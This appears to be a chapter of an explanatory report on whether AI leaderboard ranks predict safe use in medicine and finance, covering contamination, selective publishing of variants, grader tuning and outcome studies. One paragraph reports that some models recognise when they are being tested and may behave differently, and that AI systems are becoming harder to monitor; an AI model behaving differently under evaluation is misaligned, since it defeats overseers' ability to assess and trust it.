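1. The variance of S is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41.
2. A system two standard deviations above the mean therefore has a score of 2.83.
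3. Safety accounts for half the variance in scores, so on average it accounts for half of that lead. The system's expected safety is 1.4 standard deviations above the mean.

A buyer who chose this system would have done well. Now suppose some vendors tune their systems heavily to the test and others don't, so the variance of T triples. The variance of S becomes 4 and its standard deviation becomes 2. A system two standard deviations above the mean now scores 4, but safety accounts for only a quarter of the variance, so its expected safety is 1.0. The score needed for the same standing has risen 41%, while expected safety has fallen 29%. The ranking still contains some information about safety, because 1.0 is well above average.

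Tuning distorts a ranking only when vendors do it to different degrees. If every vendor raised T by exactly 1, the order would stay the same, but more systems would reach a fixed pass mark. In the original example, the share of systems reaching a pass mark of 2.83 would rise from about 2% to about 10%, although none of them had become safer.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use a similar model but split T into systematic bias, which comes from leaked questions and tuning, and random noise, which comes from luck. A longer test reduces the noise but can leave the bias untouched, so a hospital could see a very precise score that is wrong about safety.

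### Leaked questions

Contamination means that test questions or answers have entered a model's training data. It can happen by accident, since developers collect huge amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks are posted. Suppose a model can answer 60% of medical questions unaided, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 100% on that fifth and 60% on the rest, or 68% overall, and the extra eight points would move it up several places on most leaderboards.

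*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites audits that found more than 45% overlap between question-answering benchmarks and other text. It also cites a test in which GPT-4 could supply a hidden answer option 57% of the time on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. These figures concern older models and don't show how many points contamination added to any score. Outsiders struggle to measure that because they need to know at least some of the training data, which developers seldom publish.

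Esposito and Zhang argue that easy questions are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. They assume that a leaked question becomes less able to distinguish good systems from bad ones in proportion to its exposure. The best models already answer most easy questions correctly, so a small number of hard questions may provide nearly all the useful information in a contaminated benchmark.

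### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can also benefit from chance. If it tests ten equally good variants of a model and publishes only the best score, the expected gain is about 1.5 standard deviations of noise. The gain is about 0.6 with two variants and about 2.0 with 27.

Suppose a developer tests ten variants of a model on 400 questions and publishes only the best score. If each variant would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, chance gives each score a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of the ten would then score about 83% on average, although the buyer would still get a model that answers 80% correctly. The gain would be smaller if the variants failed on the same questions, as closely related models often do.

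The best-documented case of this comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which ranks general-purpose models. A visitor enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million of these contests and found that some developers could test many private variants and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025.

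Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company that competes on Arena and believed it had received less favourable treatment. As an experiment, they used Cohere's access to enter two identical copies of one of its models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

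Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was due to chance. That is correct, but a buyer who looked only at the ranks would have thought one copy was better. Arena also said that any developer could test private variants and that it had published its testing policy in March 2024.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures from its simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. Arena's simulation used identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

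Arena is probably right that luck alone adds far less than 100 points, based on a rough estimate from the scores of the identical copies. Those scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these were the usual 95% margins, one standard deviation of noise was about 11 points, and the best of ten equally good variants would gain about 17 points from luck. More votes would reduce this gain.

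The developer can also gain an advantage from real differences between variants. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job." This is a good defence if people vote for the qualities the buyer needs. If the variants differ mainly in how friendly or confident they sound, the developer is selecting for T. New votes will correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because voters liked how the variant sounded.

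Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, criticised Arena for not addressing the incentive to submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw the weaker ones. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time. Arena has since made some changes. Its policy as of April 30, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), treats a score from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. The policy provides for a public list of retired models, which the researchers had also requested. But developers may still test several private variants and withdraw them, and Arena shares those results only with the developer.

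### Tuning to the grader's taste

Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data. They held the amount of training fixed and raised the share of Arena conversations from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Larger companies may have much more of this data. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, though they did not show that either company trained on it. Under the 2026 policy, Arena still shares conversations with developers of unreleased models to help them improve.

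Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model, not human voters, as the judge. Singh and colleagues pointed to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena results. However, a high correlation across existing models does not guarantee that training for one test will raise scores on the other, because the correlation can weaken once developers optimize for a score (Goodhart's law). The experiment shows that developers can tune to a grader, but not how many points they would gain on Arena.

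*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a related concern that models may become overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on Arena. Medical benchmarks more often use a rubric for grading, but a rubric can also favor certain kinds of answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that NOHARM's automatic grader was very strict about omissions, often marking an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. A vendor could therefore raise its score by making its tool spell out every routine step. That might help an inexperienced doctor, but an experienced one might only get a longer version of the same advice.

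Changing only the prompt changed the models' scores, with no change in their medical knowledge. When the researchers asked for complete recommendations, general models scored higher and the specialised clinical tools scored lower, perhaps because the tools already had carefully written instructions.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether long answers had an unfair advantage. When they penalized answers longer than the longest expert reference, the ranking barely changed (the correlation with the original was above 0.99), so length does not explain the current order. But they tested systems from before vendors had much reason to lengthen answers to win, so it is still unknown what would happen if vendors started doing that.

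### Ranking one version and selling another

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. The ranked model was an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters, not the version people could download. Willison (2025) reproduces Arena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" and that Arena would add the downloadable version and tighten its policies. TechCrunch reported that the downloadable version then entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, so a customer who chose Maverick for its rank would have received a different model, ranked 30 places lower.

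Developers must now confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model if it finds a difference, and it requires access to the model for at least 30 days. These rules are sensible, but a hospital may use a product for years, well beyond the 30-day minimum.

An accurate model name can still mislead buyers. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for October 2026 includes entries such as "claude-sonnet-5.5-xhigh" and "GPT 6.1 Sol (Max)." The endings indicate high effort settings, which let a model do more work before it answers and usually cost more. A vendor could build its product on the same model at a cheaper setting and truthfully advertise the model's name. The April policy also let developers choose a system prompt, or standing instructions, for a public model's test. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*,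 apparently a later version of the policy, omits that permission. Under either version, the hospital's vendor will write its own instructions. Virginia's advice that police check which algorithm they were running would help a hospital too, but the hospital would also need to check the settings and instructions.

Some recent models can also recognise when they are being tested, so even the same version that was tested may behave differently in use. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching US models within a few months. In December the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) warned more generally in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that AI systems are losing several of the features that let people monitor them.

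### Medical questions with one thing changed

One way to estimate how much of a medical score reflects test-taking skill is to rerun the test after changing details that should not affect the answers, or after removing information that should be needed to answer the questions.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered questions from MedQA, an exam-style medical test. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers," which then became the right choice. A clinician checked 100 altered questions and approved 68. All six models did worse on these 68 than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and Llama 3.3 from 55 to 29. On the original questions, o3-mini led with 65, but it got 54 of the altered ones right and finished behind DeepSeek-R1.

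The researchers interpret the drops as evidence that models rely partly on familiar patterns. That is plausible, but the altered questions may also simply be harder. A candidate can often recognise a correct answer without being sure that every other option is wrong, whereas choosing "none of the other answers" requires rejecting them all. The researchers did not give the altered questions to doctors, so the study cannot show how much of the drop is specific to AI. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. The drops are still a problem for anyone who treats a MedQA score as a measure of medical reasoning, because the patient in each question had not changed.

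*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes a test in which researchers removed the images from questions published by two medical journals. Each question paired a short case description with one or more images, such as a scan or a photograph of skin. Without the images, scores dropped sharply on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions but stayed fairly stable on those from *JAMA*, which suggests that many of the *JAMA* questions could be answered from the text. Models with similar scores on the full questions also diverged sharply without the images, so the original scores did not show how much each model depended on the images.

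Wu and colleagues draw a more reassuring conclusion from similar findings by other researchers. They argue that NOHARM loses relatively little by using only text, because models do well on image benchmarks even without the images. That may be a fair argument for a tool that answers written questions, but a benchmark that models can do well on without the images hasn't tested the main job of a tool that reads scans. The same paper cites evidence that models may confidently describe images they never received, which would be dangerous in a radiology department.

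NOHARM also includes reworded cases. A language model proposed 20 changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history, and specialists chose ten that should not affect the recommendations. Every system did worse on these variants, although the specialised clinical tools declined less than the general models. Some of the decline may be statistical, because the researchers charted each system's worst result as the number of variants grew. The worst of 11 results will tend to be low even if a system varies at random, just as the best of ten tends to be high. Unstable advice can still hurt patients, whether or not the wording caused it.

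### What the defences block

Benchmark publishers have several defences, each suited to a different problem.

| Route to a higher score | Defence | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning leaked questions | Keep questions and answers hidden | A developer may see the questions when its own servers run the test |
| Collecting questions over repeated tests | Retire old questions and add new ones | New questions in the same style reward the same test skill |
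| Publishing the best of many variants | Limit submissions, or publish every score | A developer can choose between variants on its own imitation of the test |
| Ranking one version and selling another | Lock the score to a named version | A vendor can change the settings, instructions or software around the model |
| Tuning to the grader's taste | None of the above | Answers can suit the rubric without helping the patient |

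MedBench uses several of these defences. Ding and colleagues describe hidden answers, quarterly rotation, limits on how often developers can submit, and a lock that ties each submission to a version. The lock is weaker when developers choose to run the model themselves, because the platform receives only a file labelled with a version name, and its operators cannot verify what produced it.

Wohnig and colleagues would treat benchmarks like supervised exams. Questions would stay secret until the test began, every model would run in the same sealed environment, and a fixed share of the questions would be retired after each round. This would stop a developer's servers from recording the questions. However, companies with valuable closed models would have to let somebody else run them, and many would probably refuse.

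Secrecy also has a drawback for buyers, because outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes or bias. Esposito and Zhang propose hiding the questions but publishing the procedures for writing, reviewing and replacing them. Wohnig and colleagues would also release retired questions for outside inspection and never use them for new scores. Buyers could then learn about a faulty question, though only after it had affected the ranking.

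NOHARM tested whether hidden questions can expose memorisation. It released 30% of its cases in June 2026, kept the other 70% private, and then built two systems designed to cheat. One was Gemini 3.5 Flash with the public cases and the experts' recommendations in its prompt. The other was MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, after training on 330 public examples. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models in the actual comparison showed this pattern, and scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.95.

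This is good evidence against wholesale memorisation of the public cases, but smaller gains would be harder to detect. If scores vary from case to case with a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap between a model's averages on 30 public and 70 private cases would have a standard error of about 4.4 points. A five-point advantage on the public cases could therefore easily be chance. Comparing the gap with other models' gaps would help, because some of the variation comes from cases that are hard for every model. The high correlation doesn't rule out such gains either, because it would be unchanged if every developer gained five points on the public cases.

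The private cases also need protection during testing, because the researchers must send them to companies' systems. For the specialised clinical tools, Wu and colleagues requested connections that would not retain the data, but they had to rely on the companies to honour this. Each new round of testing exposes the cases again unless the researchers replace them.

A vendor could also raise its score without seeing any private case. It could collect thousands of similar consultations, grade the system's answers in NOHARM's style and train the system until it did well. Scores would rise on both the public and private cases, so comparing them would reveal nothing unusual. The improvement might reflect both better medical advice and a closer fit to the rubric, and a hospital could not tell from the score how much each contributed.

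## Medicine: does a high rank predict safe use?

Researchers can check whether a higher score reflects better medical advice or a closer fit to the rubric by comparing it with something outside the test, such as another benchmark, the decisions people make with the system's help, or what happens to patients. A score's predictive validity is how well it predicts such an outcome. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons with a second benchmark because these are the easiest to make, and studies that follow patients are rare.

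### Whether one medical benchmark predicts another

Results can differ even between exams that look alike. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares the scores of 14 models on 3,076 medical questions with those of human experts. The strongest model beat the experts by 7.7 percentage points on MedQA. It also led by 3.6 points on PubMedQA, which asks about findings in research papers, but that margin was close to what chance could produce. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian postgraduate entrance exams, no model reached the experts' 90%. A vendor could advertise the top model as better than experts, even though the results firmly support that claim on only one exam.

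How often a model's answers look harmful also depends on the questions. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used five language models to grade one small model's answers for seven kinds of harm. The graders classed 13.4% of the small model's MedQA answers as critical, but only 2.9% of its PubMedQA answers. Doctors might have graded them differently.

NOHARM should be harder for other benchmarks to predict because it starts from real consultations. In each of its 100 core cases, a primary care doctor had written to a Stanford specialist for advice about a patient. Wu and colleagues changed details that could identify the patient, then asked eight language models to suggest both good and bad responses. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 possible actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians rated each action from 1 (carrying it out could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it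 out could cause severe harm), which produced the 12,747 ratings. An error counts as severe only if all three rated it so.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and her doctor asked whether she could continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs, which Wu and colleagues present as the weaker answer. An exam question about nivolumab might never reveal this difference.

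The researchers tested 20 general models and four clinical tools, most of them on the 1,000 reworded variants as well as the core cases. The systems made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37%. This spread between systems is a strong argument for consulting a good benchmark, since a hospital that chose blindly could end up with a system that has more than eight times the severe-error rate of the best one.

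The 37%, though, comes from cases that the patients' own doctors found difficult enough to refer, so doing nothing was more dangerous than it would be at an ordinary clinic visit. The percentages also don't measure rates of injury, because no patient received the advice, and a doctor might have noticed a missing test or rejected a dangerous drug.

Whether the worst models looked safer than doing nothing also depends on how severe errors are counted. In the study's earlier version, the worst models made about 40 severe errors per 100 cases, compared with 29 for doing nothing. But a model could make several errors in the same case. The worst model by the per-case measure made at least one severe error in 22% of cases, compared with about 29% for doing nothing.

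That earlier version, which covered 31 systems, also compared NOHARM scores with other benchmarks. Safety scores correlated at 0.64 with Arena scores and at 0.61 with scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. MedQA scores had no statistically significant correlation with safety, but they correlated at 0.51 with restraint, which measures how well a system avoids actions of doubtful value. None of the outside benchmarks significantly predicted completeness, the share of cases in which a system recommended every important action.

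A correlation of 0.64 is useful but leaves plenty of room for mistakes. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the higher-ranked of two randomly chosen models would also be the safer one about 72% of the time (½ + arcsin(0.64)/π), compared with 50% for a coin toss. The correlation itself is uncertain, and its 95% interval would run from about 0.37 to 0.81 even if all 31 systems had Arena scores.

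Votes on a general chatbot site tracked medical safety, but scores on MedQA, a medical exam, did not. One possible reason is that many models score so highly on MedQA that their scores differ too little to correlate with safety. Arena rankings would probably be less useful for choosing from a hospital's final shortlist than these figures suggest, because the 31 systems ranged from weak to excellent and a shortlist usually contains only strong ones.

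### Why studies disagree about clinical tools

Wu and colleagues found that the specialised clinical tools outperformed the leading general models. Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) at NYU Langone Health reached the opposite conclusion in *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June. Soon afterwards, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the clinical tool OpenEvidence ahead of three general models.

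| | Wu and colleagues | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Doctors' written requests for specialist advice | 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench items, 100 doctors' queries to a GPT system at NYU | 620 doctors' queries to OpenEvidence, plus 187 HealthBench questions |
| Clinical tools | LiSA, Doximity Ask, OpenEvidence, Glass Health | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
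| Grading | Automated comparison with physicians' ratings of each action | Answer key for MedQA, AI graders for HealthBench, 12 physicians for the real queries | 149 physicians choosing between pairs of answers |
| Who did better | Clinical tools | General models | OpenEvidence |

The general models in the NYU study led by a wide margin on some tests. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4% on MedQA, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On HealthBench, GPT-5.2 scored 88.0 out of 100 and the two clinical tools scored 62.6 and 61.3. On the real queries, physicians gave the general models an average of 3.52 to 3.62 out of 4, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the general models also did better on most of the queries,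 so a few very bad answers do not explain the gap.

The studies disagree partly because they tested different products. OpenEvidence is the only clinical tool in all three. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the real queries at NYU, while the general models refused between 1% and 3%. The general models also differed, with GPT-5.2 in the NYU study and GPT-5.5 in the other two.

The source of the questions may matter just as much. General models won on the NYU queries, which came from doctors using a GPT system, while OpenEvidence won on Feng's, which came from its own users. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may take different kinds of questions to the two tools. If so, a company that trains its product on its own users' questions would do best on a benchmark made from those questions.

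The closest comparison between the two studies is on HealthBench, which both teams used. In the NYU study, AI graders scored OpenEvidence more than 25 points below GPT-5.2. When physicians in Feng's study compared answers to HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence's win rate on accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The difference in grading is a likely cause of these conflicting results, though the samples and product versions also differed.

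HealthBench's fixed marking criteria may explain more of the reversal than the use of AI graders does. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, but their AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best and mainly disagreed about the order of the others. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, also reports a concern from the NYU paper's peer reviewers that general models had trained on the benchmarks' answers.

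The physicians' preferences also had a weakness, in that they tended to favor longer answers. Every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons and finished last. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as those of the other two models, so length cannot fully explain its lead.

How the researchers accessed the products could also have affected the NYU result. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence said in a post on X that it had refused the NYU researchers an automated connection. If they took answers from its website instead, that may have lowered OpenEvidence's scores, since hand-tested products also scored worse in NOHARM. OpenEvidence also accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying they wanted the connection for a competing product. Eric Oermann, a senior member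 of the team, said they had disclosed the relevant interests and stood by the results.

OpenEvidence also ran the survey for Feng's study, emailing 12,000 physicians, of whom only 149 completed the evaluation. About half had OpenEvidence accounts. The researchers were not affiliated with the company, hid the products' names from the physicians and fixed their analysis in advance. OpenEvidence also did well among physicians without accounts, though its margin was smaller.

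The studies disagree less on safety than their headlines suggest. Physicians at NYU found no statistically significant safety differences between the systems, even though they preferred the general models overall. The NYU study suggests that general models explain their answers better, while NOHARM suggests that clinical tools omit fewer important actions. Neither study shows which kind of tool a hospital's own doctors will use more safely.

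### Whether a score predicts how people perform with the system

A model that does well alone may be much less useful to someone who does not know what to tell it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly relied on internet search and their own knowledge.

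Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the AI users and named relevant conditions more often.

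| | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Relevant conditions per user's answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Command R+ ranked last when working alone and first in conversation, yet its users gave the poorest answers. Some of the margins of error overlap, so the true order may have changed less than this. Still, a buyer who chose Llama 3 for its 99.2% score would have seen no clear benefit among users.

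The researchers read 30 conversations closely to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Across all conversations, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were barely able to pick out the correct suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

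Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. Models sometimes scored above 80% on these questions while people using the models scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The models' MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with their users' scores.

This is strong evidence that a MedQA score does not predict how well patients will do with a chatbot, but weaker evidence about rank. The comparison's 30 data points come from only three models and ten scenarios. They mainly show that a model's score on exam questions about a condition does not predict how well people using the model will handle a scenario involving that condition. Three models are too few to establish whether users generally do better with a higher-ranked one.

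The researchers also had a language model play the patient and consult the same assistants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real users would find difficult. A benchmark could include thousands of such conversations and still miss the mistakes that people make.

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, using models from that year. Current models are much more capable and might be better at asking about symptoms that users leave out. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether such progress would help real users or only widen the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well users perform with it. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with a frightening headache might describe it more carefully or less carefully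 than they did.

Doctors should be better than the public at telling an AI system what matters. Wu and colleagues tested 101 physicians in a randomised study in April 2026. Each physician wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases, two with ordinary references and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked.

AI assistance significantly improved the plans, but physicians with this assistance still scored below many AI systems working alone. Many made little use of GPT-5.4. Those who consulted it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and they often left appropriate actions from its responses out of their plans. Plans combining the physicians' own ideas with all of GPT-5.4's suggestions would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's. The physicians evidently had knowledge that was missing from GPT-5.4's responses, and replacing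 them with the higher-scoring system would have lost that knowledge.

This study offers some of the best support for using a benchmark to choose an assistant. The researchers picked GPT-5.4 because it was then the strongest model under one of NOHARM's prompts, and doctors did better with it. However, the researchers did not give any doctors a lower-ranked model. A model in tenth place might have helped just as much, particularly if doctors found it easier to use.

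The measure of success was another NOHARM score, so the study cannot show whether patients would have recovered faster. The grader was strict about omissions, and doctors often leave out routine advice when they write to colleagues, so part of the gap between the physicians and the AI systems may reflect how doctors write plans.

### Whether scores predict what happens to patients

Penda Health, a group of primary care clinics in Kenya, has tested an AI tool called AI Consult with real patients. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible problems with the diagnosis or treatment. In an earlier comparison of 39,849 visits, independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

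Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. ReachMD, a medical education service, reports that they assigned 52 clinical officers, who can see patients without a doctor, to use the tool and 51 to work without it. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one clinical officer describes hearing a heart murmur in an infant. She credits the tool and says she would have missed the murmur on any other day. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

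The main outcome, expert-judged treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar. But reviewers who did not know which clinicians had used the tool found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts to be safe and appropriate.

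The tool may still have affected patients' health, because treatment failed so rarely that a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. If the two groups were the same size, the results are compatible with anything from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the tool to 0.8 points more. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each clinician treated many patients. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the trial as one of the first randomised trials to examine whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes, so there is little other evidence to combine it with.

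AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, one of the models in Bean's study. The British participants did no better with GPT-4o than with internet search, whereas the Kenyan clinicians made better decisions with it. The clinicians had medical training, and the tool read their notes without their having to ask a question. A leaderboard that ranks only the underlying model would have given both uses about the same score.

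Hospitals have longer experience with sepsis alerts, which warn that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to an infection. These systems calculate risk from hospital records rather than converse, but they show how far a developer's test results can differ from performance elsewhere. Andrew Wong and colleagues examined a widely used model from the records company Epic in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They measured the chance that the model would assign a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. A perfect model would score 1 and a coin toss 0.5. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

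At the threshold the researchers studied, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised an alert for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Epic objected that the study did not reflect the tuning hospitals do before using the model. That may be a fair defence of the product, but it also means Epic's figures could not replace a hospital's own test.

Other sepsis systems have better results. Roy Adams and colleagues studied a system called TREWS at five US hospitals in 2022. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not, after adjustment for differences between patients. The researchers did not assign the response at random, so clinicians may have reacted faster in cases that were easier to treat. Still, the result suggests that an accurate alert helps patients mainly if somebody acts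 on it, and a test on old records cannot measure whether anyone would.

Very few studies compare several systems against what happened to patients. One of the better ones, *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Dana Edelson and colleagues, 2024), used 362,926 hospital encounters to compare six methods for predicting whether a patient would soon die or need intensive care. On a scale from 0.5 to 1, an AI system called eCART scored highest, at 0.895. Epic's AI-based index scored 0.808, below the 0.829 of NEWS, a simple points system that a nurse can calculate by hand.

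This ranking used real deaths and transfers, so it is better evidence of clinical value than an exam score. However, Edelson has a stake in the company that sells eCART, and the ranking measured only how well each method predicted deterioration. Researchers would have to compare hospitals using different systems to learn whether patients fare better with the top-ranked one.

Recalls record some failures after sale. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA. Wrong diagnoses or measurements were the most common reason. A recall does not necessarily mean that anyone was hurt, and a device that has not been recalled may have unreported faults. Most of these devices do not appear on public leaderboards, so the recalls cannot show whether highly ranked products fail less often.

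No published study appears to have put several ranked language models into comparable clinics and compared patient outcomes. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there was "insufficient evidence to claim that any of these systems" would improve patient outcomes. Adam Rodman, a senior researcher on NOHARM, thinks of tools like OpenEvidence as reference materials and says nobody expects reference materials to affect outcomes. Demanding a randomised trial of every medical textbook would be strange, but the comparison is weaker for a tool that writes a treatment plan for a particular patient, because a tired doctor can adopt the plan without looking anything up.

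The size of such a study helps explain why nobody has done it. The Penda trial had fewer than 5,000 patients in each group if the groups were about equal. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a tool with 2.0% treatment failures and one with 1.8%, researchers would need about 73,000 patients for each tool. The models would also keep changing during the study. Penda enrolled its last trial patient in July 2025, and by the time the results appeared the following summer, GPT-4o was several generations old.

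## Finance and law: does a high rank predict safe use?

Researchers can compare leaderboard rank with later results more easily in finance than in medicine, because a trading portfolio has a new value every day, while a clinical trial has to wait for patients to recover or get worse. Several teams have made this comparison. But profit is only a partial measure of safety, because safe deployment in finance also means avoiding unsuitable advice, unfair credit decisions and compliance failures. For example, a system can make money for a bank while steering pensioners into products that are too risky for them.

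### Chatbot rankings and trading returns

In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) gave 21 language models simulated money to invest between August and October 2025. The prices and news were live, so no model could have learned the results in training. Each model managed one portfolio of 15 large US stocks and cash, and another on Polymarket, where people bet on events such as a recession.

The researchers then compared returns with scores on Arena, the chatbot leaderboard based on visitors' votes. For stocks, the rank correlation was 0.054, which is almost no relationship. For Polymarket, it was −0.38, so models with higher Arena scores tended to do worse. Both figures are imprecise because there were only 21 models. The 95% intervals run from about −0.4 to 0.5 for stocks and from about −0.7 to 0.1 for Polymarket, so Arena rank could still be moderately useful for choosing a stock-picking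 model.

Stock results did not predict Polymarket results either. GPT-4.1 had the best stock return, at 6.3%, but lost 34% on Polymarket. All 21 models made money in stocks, but only four did on Polymarket. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the largest gain there, at 21%, but its portfolio was more than four times as volatile as a typical stock portfolio in the test. An adviser who recommended those bets for a retiree's savings would have given unsuitable advice, even though the bets paid off.

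In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe a similar mismatch in a seven-week simulation that began in November 2025. They averaged each model's scores on four general benchmarks of knowledge, coding, mathematics and factual recall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had high averages but returned 0.7% and −1.0%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 4.3%. DeepSeek-V3, with a lower average, returned 14.2%. Jiang and colleagues explain that the higher-scoring models repeated the market consensus and sold too early.

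Luck is at least as good an explanation. In LiveTradeBench a few weeks earlier, GPT-5 had ranked third of 21 in stocks and DeepSeek-V3.1, a version of the later winner, sixteenth. If ability had determined both results, the order would probably not have reversed so quickly.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect of luck by running the same models repeatedly on past markets. Two runs of one model that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a program's chance choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst of the six models differed by 8.7 points in the 2026 market. None of the 91 runs showed statistically significant skill after Wang subtracted what the market and the portfolio's general style would have earned. Wang tested small and mid-size models, so the strongest current ones may do better, but that would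 be hard to see on a leaderboard that runs each model once.

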